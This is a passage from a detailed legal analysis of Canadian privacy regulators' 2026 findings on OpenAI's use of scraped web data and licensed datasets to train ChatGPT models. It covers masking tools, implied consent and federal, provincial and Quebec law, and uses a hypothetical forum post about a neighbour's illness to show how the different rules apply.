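OpenAI's *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance. The filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials, and it may do worse in languages other than English. People whose names were rare in its training data may therefore get less protection than others.

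An independent evaluation found much lower scores. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the published version, without fine-tuning, on 32 sets of test data in 14 languages. These are some of the results:

| Type of text | Identifiers found | Masked items that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| General personal details (AI4Privacy) | 85% | 86% |
| Customer support, English | 84% | 46% |
| Medical | 82% | 32% |
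| Legal | 81% | 31% |
| General personal details (Nemotron) | 70% | 46% |
| Financial, English | 49% | 64% |

The model did best on details with a regular format, such as email addresses and telephone numbers, and worst on names and postal addresses. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), the model also caught 99.4% of email addresses in AI4Privacy data under a strict limit on false alarms. Names matter more for the Canadian case, because masking the name is supposed to make the rest of a forum post harmless.

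Uppala also found that the model did very poorly on names in Arabic and Cyrillic script. In French, which matters in Quebec, the model did slightly better than in English on customer-support text but worse on a general test of name recognition. Some of the low scores on that test may be misleading, since many of the people named in it are probably public figures, whom the model is meant to leave alone.

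The independent results show that 98% on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar text, but they do not disprove OpenAI's figures. Uppala counted an item as found only if the model marked its exact beginning and end, so a name masked with one character too many counted as a miss. OpenAI's internal version is also fine-tuned, which can help a great deal. OpenAI reports that a little extra training raised a combined score for recall and precision from 54% to 96% on one specialised task. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured the internal tool on the web pages it was built to clean.

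In their news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners claim more than this evidence supports. They state that OpenAI "has significantly limited" the personal information used to train new models. In the full report, the federal regulator accepts only that the tool, together with other safeguards, "can significantly reduce the risk".

### Was a milder method available at the time?

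The regulators concluded from the existence of the new tool that "with innovation and forethought" OpenAI could have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less intrusively, at a comparable cost and with comparable results. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because what a company can do in 2025 is poor evidence of what it could have done in 2022.

OpenAI wrote that it built Privacy Filter with its "most advanced language models", and de Bourcy and colleagues used a model from the GPT-5 family to label some of the training data for the published version. OpenAI had no such model when it trained GPT-3.5, so it could not have built the tool this way then. The regulators also gave no cost figures. By adding "with innovation", they changed the question from whether a milder method existed to whether OpenAI should have invented one.

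Yet the regulators' conclusion may well be right, because their findings contain better evidence for it elsewhere. When OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it was already using another company's filter to remove identifiers from users' conversations, but it applied no comparable masking to the web data. It was also already sorting websites by category, so it could have removed the people-search sites before GPT-4, or left out sites for children.

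Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model published in 2020, on about 500 labelled examples. The tuned model outscored the untuned Privacy Filter on the AI4Privacy data, 0.89 to 0.86 on the combined measure, where 1 is perfect. The comparison somewhat favours the older model, because Uppala gave it credit for partial matches. It also learned only to find personal details, not to separate private people from public figures. Still, the result suggests that a competent team could have built a useful name-masking tool before ChatGPT's launch.

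The difficulty of filtering web data does not explain why OpenAI masked nothing at all in it. OpenAI could reasonably have answered that running a filter over trillions of words costs far more than running it over a small sample of chats. The old filter also produced many more false alarms, and across the whole web it might have stripped out large numbers of historical figures, authors and fictional characters. These are reasons to expect a rougher result, perhaps with a somewhat worse model.

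The later models support the regulators' position on effectiveness. OpenAI says it used the new masking tool throughout the training of its current models and did not build them on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A company can therefore use masking and still produce a capable chatbot, though this does not show what masking would have cost in 2022.

The regulators found OpenAI's use of conversations proportionate, though whether users had validly consented to it was a separate question. OpenAI used only a small subset, separated it from users' accounts, filtered it, told human reviewers to exclude personal information and let account holders opt out. The regulators reached this finding even though they knew that the old filter left opinions and other sensitive details in place. So for web data, they were asking OpenAI to make a serious effort to reduce the risk, not to eliminate it.

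### How freedom of expression entered the balance

Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of expression, which covers almost any activity that conveys meaning. The regulators reasoned that prompts and answers in ChatGPT may count as expression, so restricting the service could restrict its users' expression. OpenAI asked them to take Charter values into account, and the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators agreed to do so. Quebec's CAI dealt with Charter arguments separately.

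The three regulators followed an approach that the federal regulator had used in 2025 in a case about Google search results. It comes from *Doré v. Barreau du Québec* (2012), in which the Supreme Court required officials who apply a statute to balance its aims against the Charter protections at stake. They also relied on a Federal Court of Appeal ruling that calls for "flexibility, common sense, and pragmatism" in reading PIPEDA.

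Freedom of expression did not prevent an adverse finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it was part of the reasoning about the remedy. The federal regulator cited the balance between expression and privacy when it classed the web-data problem as conditionally resolved. It also relied on the filtering tool, OpenAI's retirement of the two models, and OpenAI's promise to publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices.

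The regulators had originally recommended a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, including social media and forums. OpenAI did not promise this, and the federal regulator accepted masking instead. There is a respectable free-expression case for that result, since a model trained without forums would have less data on how ordinary people talk and what they discuss. But the federal regulator stated the balance in a sentence, without spelling out that case or comparing what users would lose under the stricter rule with what the people in the data would gain.

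Freedom of expression is also a reason to protect privacy. The regulators had warned that people might speak less openly online if they learned how companies used their words, and it is hard to rank a chatbot user's freedom to ask questions above a forum member's freedom to post.

The regulators had found both the collection and the use of web data excessive, and masking applies only to the use. It limits what a model learns about a private person, but OpenAI still copies the page with the person's name on it.

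The CAI applied Quebec's necessity test and reached the same result as the federal regulator on this issue, finding that the new measures "could sufficiently minimize" the effect of the collection. British Columbia and Alberta agreed that the original collection was excessive but did not declare that problem resolved. Their main objection to OpenAI's web data was the lack of consent.

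## Consent for web data under the federal, British Columbia and Alberta laws

OpenAI relied on implied rather than express consent to train its models on people's words from web pages and licensed datasets. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected that argument for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For later models, the federal regulator accepted implied consent, but the two provincial regulators held that better safeguards could not meet their statutes' consent requirements.

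OpenAI argued that privacy statutes may not suit a technology whose developer has no direct relationship with the people in its data. It gave six grounds for implied consent:

1. Training AI models brings people large benefits.
2. Models need a great deal of text to learn how language works.
3. OpenAI cannot notify people individually, because it cannot identify and locate them from raw, unstructured text.
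4. It explains its practices to the public in its privacy policy and terms of use.
5. It reduces the risk by excluding some websites and content, and it does not build profiles of people.
6. On balance, the interests involved favour letting people opt out over asking them first.

Only the public explanations and the opt-out have much bearing on whether anyone agreed. The other grounds are reasons for letting a company proceed without agreement. European law sometimes accepts such reasons, allowing a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests", subject to explicit safeguards. Canadian law has no equivalent, as law professor Teresa Scassa explains in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026).

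The regulators replied that consent is a core requirement of all three statutes, subject only to their written exceptions. They agreed that AI makes consent harder to obtain, but said that only Parliament and the provincial legislatures could change the rules. Diane McLeod, Alberta's commissioner, was skeptical that the law had caught OpenAI unprepared. She pointed out in OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) that ChatGPT arrived nearly two decades after privacy law began to cover Canadian businesses.

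### Why implied consent failed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The regulators' joint guidelines generally require express consent for sensitive information, and the regulators had already inferred that the training data contained a lot of it. OpenAI replied that a dataset's size does not make it sensitive and that the pages were open to everyone. It was right about size, but being part of a large dataset does not make a sentence about someone's cancer any less sensitive.

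The regulators ruled out implied consent for medical details, political opinions and similar information because it was sensitive. For harmless material, such as a signed recipe or a toaster review, they relied instead on what people could reasonably have expected.

Some of the text was years or decades old when OpenAI used it, and its writers could not have expected it to be used to train a kind of product that did not yet exist. Most people also would not have known about the training while it was happening, so they had no reason to look for an opt-out. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners cited *Englander v. TELUS* (2004), a Federal Court of Appeal case about telephone listings, for the principle that consent can be invalid if people do not know they may opt out.

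OpenAI suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT might have led some people to its website, where they could learn about its practices. The regulators called this speculative and said it put too much burden on individuals. Anyone who visited the site would have found only a vague account of the sources, and OpenAI would already have had their information.

The regulators also rejected the idea that people consent to training when they post under a website's terms of service without using its privacy settings. Studies show that most people do not read such terms or struggle to understand them, and some sites make their privacy settings confusing. People post to keep up with friends, review a product or join a discussion, and these purposes have no obvious connection to training a model for a company they have never dealt with.

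Implied consent is even harder to apply to posts about other people. OpenAI argued that it could reasonably treat anything on the open web as lawfully and appropriately published, since the law offers remedies when it is not. The regulators replied that people may not know that someone has posted about them.

The guidelines draw on *Royal Bank of Canada v. Trang* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that two borrowers had impliedly consented to their mortgage lender telling another creditor how much they still owed. The court could consider what someone who takes out a mortgage should expect, but a person whom a stranger describes on a forum has done nothing from which to infer consent.

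Scraping also reduces people's control over what they post online. They can edit or delete a social media post, but that does not change any copy that OpenAI or a web archive has already made.

Finally, the regulators considered whether people had a real choice. Under the guidelines, a business can insist on consent only for information integral to its service. ChatGPT needs a great deal of text, but not any particular person's, so OpenAI had to let people refuse. OpenAI said that people could ask it to filter their information out of future training and remove it from ChatGPT's answers. This works only if OpenAI can link the information directly and uniquely to the person who asks, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it cannot identify people in its raw data. The process also comes too late to keep the information out of models that OpenAI has already trained.

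For licensed data, OpenAI relied on its contracts with suppliers. When it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, suppliers had to promise that they had complied with data protection law. Later contracts added assurances that any personal information had already been published and that suppliers had obtained consent where necessary, for instance from models in stock photographs. The regulators accepted that such contracts can be part of a proper system if OpenAI also checks whether suppliers keep their promises.

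### The comparison with search engines

OpenAI's best argument about expectations was that companies had been copying the web for decades. Search engines, archives and academic researchers use crawlers, and people who post publicly know that strangers can find what they write. OpenAI cited the 2025 ruling on Clearview AI, in which Alberta's Court of King's Bench said that people who post material without using privacy settings expect search engines to index it, and that indexing is "sometimes the point" of posting that way. OpenAI acknowledged that the remark concerned search engines, but argued that search engines and its own technology both use public web data for socially useful purposes.

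The regulators accepted that adults who post openly may have a reduced expectation of privacy, but not that they have none. They distinguished ChatGPT from search engines, which help people find existing pages, because ChatGPT writes new text that may include plausible falsehoods about real people. They also noted that search engines were familiar by 2022, while generative AI was not.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized this reasoning in *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026). It argued that search engines, translation systems and spam filters all began by using data in ways that consumers did not fully anticipate. It said regulators should ask whether training materially increases the harm to people whose information is already public, and that the Canadian regulators never explained why a language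 model should be treated differently from a search engine.

The last claim goes too far, since the regulators did give the reason that ChatGPT can invent things about people. But ITIF has a point about novelty, because on the regulators' reasoning the first search engines would also have lacked implied consent until enough people had become used to them. The regulators wrote that expectations about search "may have evolved over time", but didn't say whether indexing had been lawful in the meantime.

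The regulators' own point about control provides a better distinction, although they did not use it to answer the search-engine argument. If somebody deletes a forum post, a search engine will normally drop it after its crawler next visits the page, but a model already trained on a copy of the post does not change. Someone who accepts being searchable today has therefore not necessarily accepted permanent use of everything they once wrote.

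The Alberta court's remark also concerned people who post material themselves, so it is little help to OpenAI with information that a relative, former partner or neighbour posted about someone else.

### "Publicly accessible" and "publicly available"

Each Act exempts "publicly available" information from its consent requirement, but the regulations define that phrase much more narrowly than anything on the open web. British Columbia's list includes directories, registries and publications, but not social media sites or search engines. In 2018, the federal regulator decided that a company could not use the federal exemption to copy millions of Canadians' Facebook profiles.

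Alberta's rule for publications also requires that it be reasonable to assume the person provided the information. A newspaper interview in which a woman discusses her illness would probably meet this condition, but a stranger's post about her illness would not. Indiscriminate scraping collects both kinds of text.

OpenAI did not rely on the exception for its web data. It said the exception might cover some licensed datasets, such as articles from the Guardian Media Group or News Corp. The regulators did not rule this out, but noted that only a small share of the training data was licensed.

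ITIF objects that these definitions predate AI and make it impossible to build a large training set lawfully, because no company can ask billions of people for express consent. This practical problem is a good argument for amending the regulations, but it does not show that the regulators misread them. ITIF itself accepts that the federal regulator applied the definitions as written.

The courts may still widen the exception. In the Clearview case, the Alberta court struck the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper" from the province's definition. According to Scassa, it did so because the restriction was inconsistent with freedom of expression. The Clearview litigation is unfinished, but the regulators wrote that no outcome would change their overall conclusion about OpenAI. That prediction is fairly safe in Alberta, where the court left in place the condition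 about who provided the information. A wide enough ruling could still exempt many posts that people wrote about themselves.

### Why the federal regulator accepted implied consent for later models

Up to this point the three regulators agreed. They parted over the safeguards that OpenAI described in September 2025, above all the filtering tool.

The federal regulator relied on the same measures it had cited on proportionality, including the tool, the retirement of the two older models and the promised blog post. It also reasoned that since 2022 a great many people had used ChatGPT, and search engines had begun to include AI summaries in their results. People were therefore more likely to know roughly how companies train AI models, and to expect that training to use public web pages.

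The regulator cited two Supreme Court decisions in support. In *Telus v. Federation of Canadian Municipalities* (2025), a dispute about 5G equipment, the court said that a statute's meaning is not "frozen in time" and can evolve with technology. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), a case about police heat cameras, the court recognised that reasonable expectations of privacy can change as technology does.

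The federal regulator acknowledged that OpenAI's future datasets would still contain some information about private individuals, including old posts and posts by third parties. It accepted that this might be a small part of the data. It also weighed privacy against freedom of expression and the commercial use of information for proper purposes. On that basis, it decided that OpenAI may rely on implied consent where the company has "significantly and meaningfully mitigated" the risk to privacy.

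The law firm MLT Aikins, in *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026), warns companies that changing social norms are not enough without real safeguards. Lyndsay Wasser of McMillan LLP writes in *OpenAI Investigation Highlights The Need For Privacy Law Reform In Canada* (2026) that developers of new technologies probably cannot make the same argument about social norms, because the public does not yet know about their products.

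### What section 8 of the provincial Acts requires

Section 8 of each provincial Act sets out the few ways in which a person can consent without expressly saying so.

| Form of consent | Conditions | Does scraping meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit consent (BC, s. 8(1)) | The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person at the time, and the person voluntarily gives the information to the organisation for that purpose | No. People did not give their posts to OpenAI or provide them for training |
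| Deemed consent (Alberta, s. 8(2)) | The person voluntarily gives the information to the organisation for that purpose, and it is reasonable to do so | No, for the same reason |
| Consent to disclosure (Alberta, s. 8(2.1)) | The person has agreed that one organisation may disclose the information to another for a particular purpose | Not ordinarily, since people have not agreed to such a disclosure |
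| Insurance and benefit plans (BC, s. 8(2); Alberta, s. 8(2.2)) | The person benefits from a plan for which somebody else applied | No. The rule has nothing to do with training data |
| Consent by notice (BC, s. 8(3); Alberta, s. 8(3)) | The organisation gives the person an understandable notice and a reasonable chance to refuse, the person does not refuse, and the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is | No. OpenAI did not show that the people concerned had received a notice |

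The regulators went through all of these except Alberta's rule on consent to disclosure, which they quoted but did not discuss.

An organisation that relies on notice for consent must provide the notice to the individual, and OpenAI had argued that it could not contact the people in its data. This is an obstacle to using notice, even though it looks like the most promising form of consent for a company that favours an opt-out. A privacy policy on OpenAI's own website is not a substitute, because most of those people will never see it. OpenAI also cannot rely on the consent that people gave to the original website. The BC Act states that implicit consent for one purpose does not permit use for another, so a person who posts a question on a gardening forum to get advice has not implicitly consented to OpenAI's use of it for a different purpose.

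Public familiarity with AI could help OpenAI meet one of British Columbia's conditions, that the purpose be obvious to a reasonable person. Masking names could make the use of the data more reasonable under the notice rule. But a business must meet all the conditions for a given form of consent, so the provincial regulators held that neither changing expectations nor reduced risk could establish consent under their Acts, and they found the problem unresolved.

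The federal government's declaration that these Acts are "substantially similar" to PIPEDA did not change that result. The two regulators pointed out that similar laws can still differ in particular provisions. Scassa suggests that the British Columbia and Alberta commissioners might have liked to be as flexible as their federal counterpart, but that the wording of their statutes prevented it.

### One forum post under the three laws

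Suppose that in 2012 a man wrote on a public forum: "My neighbour Anna Novak has just found out that she has multiple sclerosis." Anna never saw the post. A web archive copied the page in 2013, the man deleted the post two years later, and OpenAI took the text from the archive to train GPT-3.5.

Under PIPEDA, OpenAI needed Anna's express consent because the post concerns her health. Even without that rule, she could not have expected anyone to use the post for training, since she did not know it existed. The forum is also not a "publicly available" source. OpenAI therefore broke the law, and the federal and provincial regulators would agree on this.

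Now suppose OpenAI uses the same archived page to train a current model. If the masking tool works, it removes Anna's name, and the model learns from a sentence about an unnamed neighbour with multiple sclerosis. If the tool misses her name, the training text contains both her identity and her diagnosis. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for private medical details, which gives her some further protection. The federal regulator's reasoning appears to allow OpenAI to rely on implied consent in either case, as long as such misses are rare and the safeguards work well overall.

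If Anna lives in Vancouver, the BC Act applies differently. She did not consent implicitly, because she did not give the information to OpenAI, and she received no notice. The masking tool may protect her, but she still neither provided the information nor received notice. OpenAI also collected her name when it copied the page, before it masked anything.

If she lives in Calgary, OpenAI fails Alberta's tests for deemed consent and notice in the same way. She has not agreed to let the forum disclose her information to anyone. The exception for publicly available information does not apply either, because the words "my neighbour" show that somebody else provided the information.

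The result is less certain in Alberta if Anna wrote the post herself. It would then be reasonable to assume that she provided the information, and OpenAI could argue that an open forum counts as a publication. The Clearview appeal could decide whether that argument works. In British Columbia, she still would not have given the post to OpenAI for training, and under PIPEDA, the post would still be about her health.

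### Can public familiarity stand in for consent?

The federal regulator's approach works best for new posts by adults about themselves. If someone publishes a film review in 2026 knowing that companies train models on such pages, a regulator might infer that they accept this use. Search engines became an ordinary part of posting online in much the same way.

Other people's familiarity with chatbots is not evidence that Anna agreed to the use of a post she has never seen. PIPEDA also provides that consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect people to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. The federal regulator found that OpenAI had broken this rule with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but did not explain how consent from someone in Anna's position would meet it for a later model. The Supreme Court's remarks about evolving statutes allow an old word to cover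 a new technology, but they do not remove the requirement for consent.

Even for people who do post about themselves, there is little evidence that expectations have changed. The federal regulator pointed to the spread of AI products but cited no survey of what people know about training data. Many people use ChatGPT without wondering where its text came from. All three regulators had found that, even after ChatGPT's release, someone posting without privacy settings would not reasonably have expected their content to become training data. The federal regulator did not say when this had changed.

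ITIF raises a different objection, that a practice should not become lawful merely because the public has got used to it. Under that rule, the company that introduces a technology breaks the law, and its later competitors benefit from the publicity. This is a real weakness in the federal reasoning, although familiarity was only part of it. ITIF is wrong, however, to say that the regulator did not meaningfully engage with OpenAI's safeguards. Those safeguards were essential to the decision in OpenAI's favour, and OpenAI had not applied the most important one to the two models that failed.

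The federal test is closer to a judgement about risk than a finding of consent. Scassa writes that implied consent is often a convenient fiction, but that here it "moves closer to fantasy", because the regulator is using it in place of legitimate interests. She blames the outdated statute more than the regulator, and sees value in a negotiated result that improved OpenAI's practices and probably avoided litigation. Wasser, who advises businesses, also thinks that PIPEDA forces regulators to stretch consent almost to breaking point so that some legitimate businesses can operate at all.

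The pragmatic argument is serious because Anna gains more from a tool that removes her name than from a ruling that OpenAI should have asked her, which it could not do. But calling the result consent misleadingly suggests that she had a say. An openly stated test of risks and benefits would require a company to justify using her information without pretending that she had agreed.

### Could any web-trained model comply in British Columbia and Alberta?

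The provincial regulators state their conclusion more strongly in some documents than in others. In the joint report, they find that OpenAI may not rely on implicit, deemed or notice consent if it trains models the way it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they decline to decide about future models. OIPC Alberta goes further in its news release, writing that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for its scraped data under either provincial Act. OIPC BC goes further still in its *OpenAI Investigation Report of Findings*, writing that OpenAI would remain in breach even if it carried out every recommendation, because the BC Act is "fundamentally incompatible" with how large language models work.

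Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings*, an article for businesses, reports that the regulators did not find generative AI inherently incompatible with Canadian privacy law. This is a fair reading of the joint report, which accepted that developing ChatGPT was a proper purpose, but the article does not convey how categorical British Columbia's office was about its own statute.

The stronger provincial statements seem right about indiscriminate scraping, because nothing OpenAI does to a page after copying it can change whom the author gave it to, or why. A developer might comply by using only text that does not identify anyone and sources that the regulations treat as publicly available. It might also work with websites that ask their members for permission. Members who agreed to let a forum pass their posts to OpenAI for training, for example, would have given express consent. In Alberta, the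 rule on consent to disclosure would then also cover OpenAI's collection of those posts.

Such an arrangement still would not cover neighbours like Anna, so the forum would have to remove information about other people before sharing any data. The dataset would be much smaller and more expensive, and nobody has shown that consenting websites could supply enough of the informal writing that OpenAI says its models need. "Fundamentally incompatible" therefore fits the way companies currently build general-purpose chatbots, but it does not apply to every language model.

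The strict reading of section 8 would also create a problem for search engines. They copy pages that people gave to someone else, usually without notifying anyone the pages mention, so they would lack consent for much of what they index. This suggests that the statutes fit the web poorly, but a regulator still cannot ignore their conditions.

Michael Harvey, British Columbia's commissioner, shares much of the critics' frustration with these rules. In *We need a new social contract for the Information Age* (Vancouver Sun, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had scraped personal information without any form of consent that the BC Act recognises. He also called for other legal grounds, with strong safeguards, where consent is not feasible. Wasser reports that Harvey suggested "legitimate interests" as one such ground in a letter to the provincial minister responsible for the Act. In *To build trust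 in the Information Age* (2026), Harvey, Kim and Boivin argue that consent should remain the starting point of privacy law, but that people cannot realistically control their information as they once did.

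## Consent for web data under Quebec law

Quebec's CAI agreed with the other three regulators that OpenAI had broken the law when it used web data to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for a different reason. The CAI accepted that people can consent to scraping for AI training, and that some may have done so, but OpenAI could not show who had.

### How the Quebec rules work

Section 6 of LégisQuébec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) generally requires a business to have a person's consent to collect information about them from a third party. There are narrow exceptions for collection that another law authorises, and for some cases in which a business has a serious and legitimate reason and needs the third party to serve the person's interests in time or to make sure the information is accurate. None of these exceptions obviously covers web crawling.

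A business that collects personal information directly from someone must explain its purposes, its methods, and the person's rights to see and correct the information and to withdraw consent. It generally needs consent to use the information for a new purpose or to pass it to anyone else, and that consent must be express if the information is sensitive. The Act allows some new uses without consent, such as research on data from which the business has removed direct identifiers. The CAI said in a single sentence that none of these exceptions applied to OpenAI.

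For a child under 14, a parent or tutor (the Quebec term for a legal guardian) must consent, unless collecting the information from the child is clearly for the child's benefit. From the age of 14, either the teenager or the parent can consent.

Most scraped text falls under the rules on collection from third parties. The CAI considers that a crawler collects directly from a person only in rare cases, such as when it copies that person's own web page. Social network users license the network to publish their posts, so a crawler generally collects the posts from the network rather than from the users. When a crawler does collect directly from a person, the Act requires OpenAI to inform that person at the time, but the CAI did not explain how a crawler could do that.

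OpenAI argued that section 13, the rule against passing on information without consent, did not apply. It said that the section covers whoever hands information over, and that applying it to collection would make the Act's separate collection rules redundant. The CAI replied that whenever one organisation communicates information, another collects it. OpenAI's reading of the wording is reasonable, since a forum that publishes someone's details without consent is the one that breaks section 13. But section 6 already covers OpenAI's collection of those details, and section 13 plainly applies to OpenAI when ChatGPT reveals them to a user.

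### The exception for journalism, history and genealogy

As a fallback, OpenAI argued that its training data in general was exempt from all these rules. The Quebec Act does not apply to journalistic, historical or genealogical material that someone collects, holds, uses or communicates "for the legitimate information of the public". OpenAI said this exception covered its data because training is an expressive activity that helps people learn about current events, history, science and culture.

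The exception has three parts: there must be collection, holding, use or communication; it must involve journalistic, historical or genealogical material; and the purpose must be to inform the public legitimately. OpenAI took this test from *Institut généalogique Drouin c. Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec* (2021), a Cour du Québec case that the CAI lost. A genealogy company was giving customers access to Quebec marriage forms from 1926 to 1996, some of which recorded the couple's religion, schooling, employers and racial origin. The CAI had ordered the company to remove such details at the request of the people concerned, reasoning that the company could not use the forms legitimately if the government had released them unlawfully.

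The judge disagreed. He held that the test is how someone uses the material, and whether it is real information or a cover for something like extortion or defamation. In his view, how they obtained it is irrelevant, as it is for a journalist who receives a leaked document.

This reasoning could help OpenAI with the third part of the test, because it would not matter whether a website had published something improperly. OpenAI also met the first part, since it had clearly collected and used the text. But everyone in the Drouin case agreed that the marriage forms were genealogical material, whereas the CAI did not accept that OpenAI's material was journalistic.

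The Act does not define journalistic material, so the CAI used three criteria from the Federal Court's Globe24h ruling. It found that ChatGPT's output met none of them:

1. Journalism is meant to inform a community about issues the community values. ChatGPT answers questions that individuals ask for themselves, and its models work from statistics without considering which issues matter to a community.
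2. Journalism involves an element of original production. The models can create content to some extent, but the CAI said that working out which words are likely to come next does not involve a journalist's editorial judgement.
3. Journalists follow a deliberate discipline intended to describe facts and opinions accurately and fairly. ChatGPT's answers are partly random and sometimes false, and OpenAI does not fully control them.

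The third reason is the strongest. The first is weaker because a newspaper's archive is still journalism when someone searches it to answer a private question. The second depends on what counts as original, since ChatGPT's text is often new even though no editor chose it.

The exception could also apply to the text used to train the models. The CAI followed the Alberta Court of Appeal, which had held, in interpreting a similar exception, that not everything posted online is journalism. That is clearly true of product reviews and forum gossip. But the CAI accepted that the exception may cover datasets that OpenAI licenses from recognised news publishers. It did not extend this to all licensed data, because OpenAI had not specifically identified its partners and the CAI did not know where their information came from.

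The concession on news archives is hard to reconcile with the Drouin ruling. A newspaper publishes an article to inform the public, but OpenAI uses the article to train a model whose answers, according to the CAI, are not journalism. The CAI did not explain how training meets the third part of the test. If training does meet it, the licence should make no difference under this exception, because an article copied from a newspaper's website is as journalistic as a licensed copy. The CAI also gave no test for historical material, which could matter for digitised archives and biographies.

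### Why the CAI did not weigh freedom of expression

OpenAI asked the CAI to interpret the exception and the consent rules in light of freedom of expression. The other three regulators had taken Charter values into account when they assessed OpenAI's purpose. The CAI refused because it considered that such balancing belongs in discretionary decisions, and it had no discretion over whether a text is journalistic material or whether a website told its users what would happen to their posts. It cited several rulings in support, including those of the British Columbia courts on Clearview.

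This reasoning is convincing for the duty to inform, because whether the website told its users does not depend on ChatGPT's social value. It is less convincing for "journalistic material", which the legislature left undefined. Canadian courts sometimes consult Charter values when a statute is genuinely ambiguous, so OpenAI would have an argument on appeal. It could also challenge the Act itself as too restrictive, as Clearview did with some success in Alberta.

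### What OpenAI could not show

OpenAI again relied on implied consent for text that people had posted without restrictions. The CAI replied that information does not become public under the Quebec Act merely because it is online. The Act exempts only information "which by law is public" and details of a person's job, such as the title and work telephone number a company might list on its staff page.

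The CAI said that a website's terms of service and privacy policy may have informed users well enough for them to consent to scraping for AI training, and it did not presume that people had refused consent. Its example was Wikipedia, whose privacy policy warns contributors that each edit creates a permanent public record. The CAI asked whether this warning was specific enough to cover AI training, but did not decide. It considered it best practice for websites to mention training expressly.

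The CAI also said, in OpenAI's favour, that a reasonable and well-informed person knows that third parties could use what they publish for other legitimate purposes, depending on the person's age and how clear the website's information was. This is hard to reconcile with section 14 of the Act, which requires consent to be for specific purposes. It also differs in tone from the other regulators' finding that people could not have expected their posts to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The remark does not help OpenAI with posts about other people. OpenAI wanted to presume that the people described had authorised such posts, but the CAI said the company should look at the context and, if in doubt, not collect them.

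The CAI could not apply these principles to OpenAI's data, because the evidence did not fully identify the websites from which GPTBot and Common Crawl had taken text. The CAI considered that a business should be able to document the context in which information was collected. OpenAI had not done so, and the CAI concluded that the company had failed to demonstrate compliance with the rules on collection, use, communication and consent. Because this finding is based on missing evidence, it does not establish that any particular person in the data was uninformed.

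The CAI recommended two kinds of check, both for text that OpenAI scrapes itself and for text that others have scraped:

- whether people were clearly told, when they first provided their information, that it would become public and that third parties could collect it, use it (in particular to train AI models) and pass it on;
- whether the information reached OpenAI without the consent of the person it describes or, for a child under 14, of a parent or tutor.

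If Anna Novak lives in Montreal, these checks would require OpenAI to notice that the forum post about her multiple sclerosis describes someone other than its author, and to leave the post out unless the company had reason to think she had agreed. If Anna wrote the post herself in 2012, whether OpenAI could include it would depend on what the forum had told her. A forum's terms from that year are very unlikely to mention training language models.

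### Licensed data

The CAI was much less critical of OpenAI's use of licensed data, for which OpenAI again relied on its suppliers' contractual assurances. The CAI saw a copy of an agreement and noted that the terms had become more precise over time. It found that OpenAI's current contractual practices comply with the Quebec Act, unless contrary evidence emerges. The finding does not cover earlier contracts.

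Outsiders cannot judge the contracts for themselves because the version of the joint report published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta has two paragraphs blacked out in the passage about them.

It makes some sense to treat licensed and scraped data differently. OpenAI can ask a supplier to prove its promise and can sue if the promise is false, whereas nobody makes any promise about a scraped page. But a promise is not evidence that anyone consented. The law firm McMillan notes in an article on Mondaq that sixteen privacy authorities, including Canada's federal regulator, warned in October 2024 that contractual terms cannot by themselves make scraping lawful. The CAI encouraged OpenAI to audit its licensed sources as well, and agreed with the other regulators that the company should monitor whether suppliers keep their promises.

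### Can anyone check trillions of words?

Nobody could check every web page individually. At one second per page, a person would need nearly 8,000 years to get through the 250 billion pages in Common Crawl's archive, which grows by three to five billion pages every month.

But a single set of terms usually covers a whole website, so OpenAI could check many pages at once. As an illustration, spending two hours on each of 10,000 large websites would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen people. That cost would be modest for a company of OpenAI's size, and software could do much of the reading.

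Older text is a bigger problem because OpenAI would need the terms that applied when each person posted, and few websites mentioned AI training before ChatGPT existed. Some website owners say their terms forbid what OpenAI did. According to the law firm BD&P's *Scraping, Copyright, and AI Development*, VerticalScope is suing OpenAI for breaching its websites' terms of use, among other claims. If the CAI applied its first check literally, OpenAI would have to discard most of its older web text. The remark about well-informed people might allow a more lenient reading, but the CAI did not say so.

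A website's terms also don't show whether a particular post is about someone other than its author, so software would have to look for such posts. OpenAI could perhaps adapt its filtering tool to discard passages about private individuals instead of masking their names, but the tool could not determine whether Anna had agreed to her neighbour's post.

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) does not appear to expect perfection. It recommended "any reasonable process or measure" to ensure that people were informed, and its *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026) refers simply to reasonable measures at the time of collection. A developer could make a respectable case that it met this standard if it kept a list of its sources, excluded children's websites and sites whose terms forbid reuse, and discarded most passages about private third parties.

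The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) did not say how many mistakes would be acceptable, or how old a website's terms could be before they stopped counting as notice. A month later, it asked Quebec's legislature to define and regulate the scraping of personal information (*Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026*, 2026).

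## Training on users' conversations

OpenAI could use its website or app to tell ChatGPT's users about training and ask whether they agreed, but it had no contact with most of the people whose words it took from the web.

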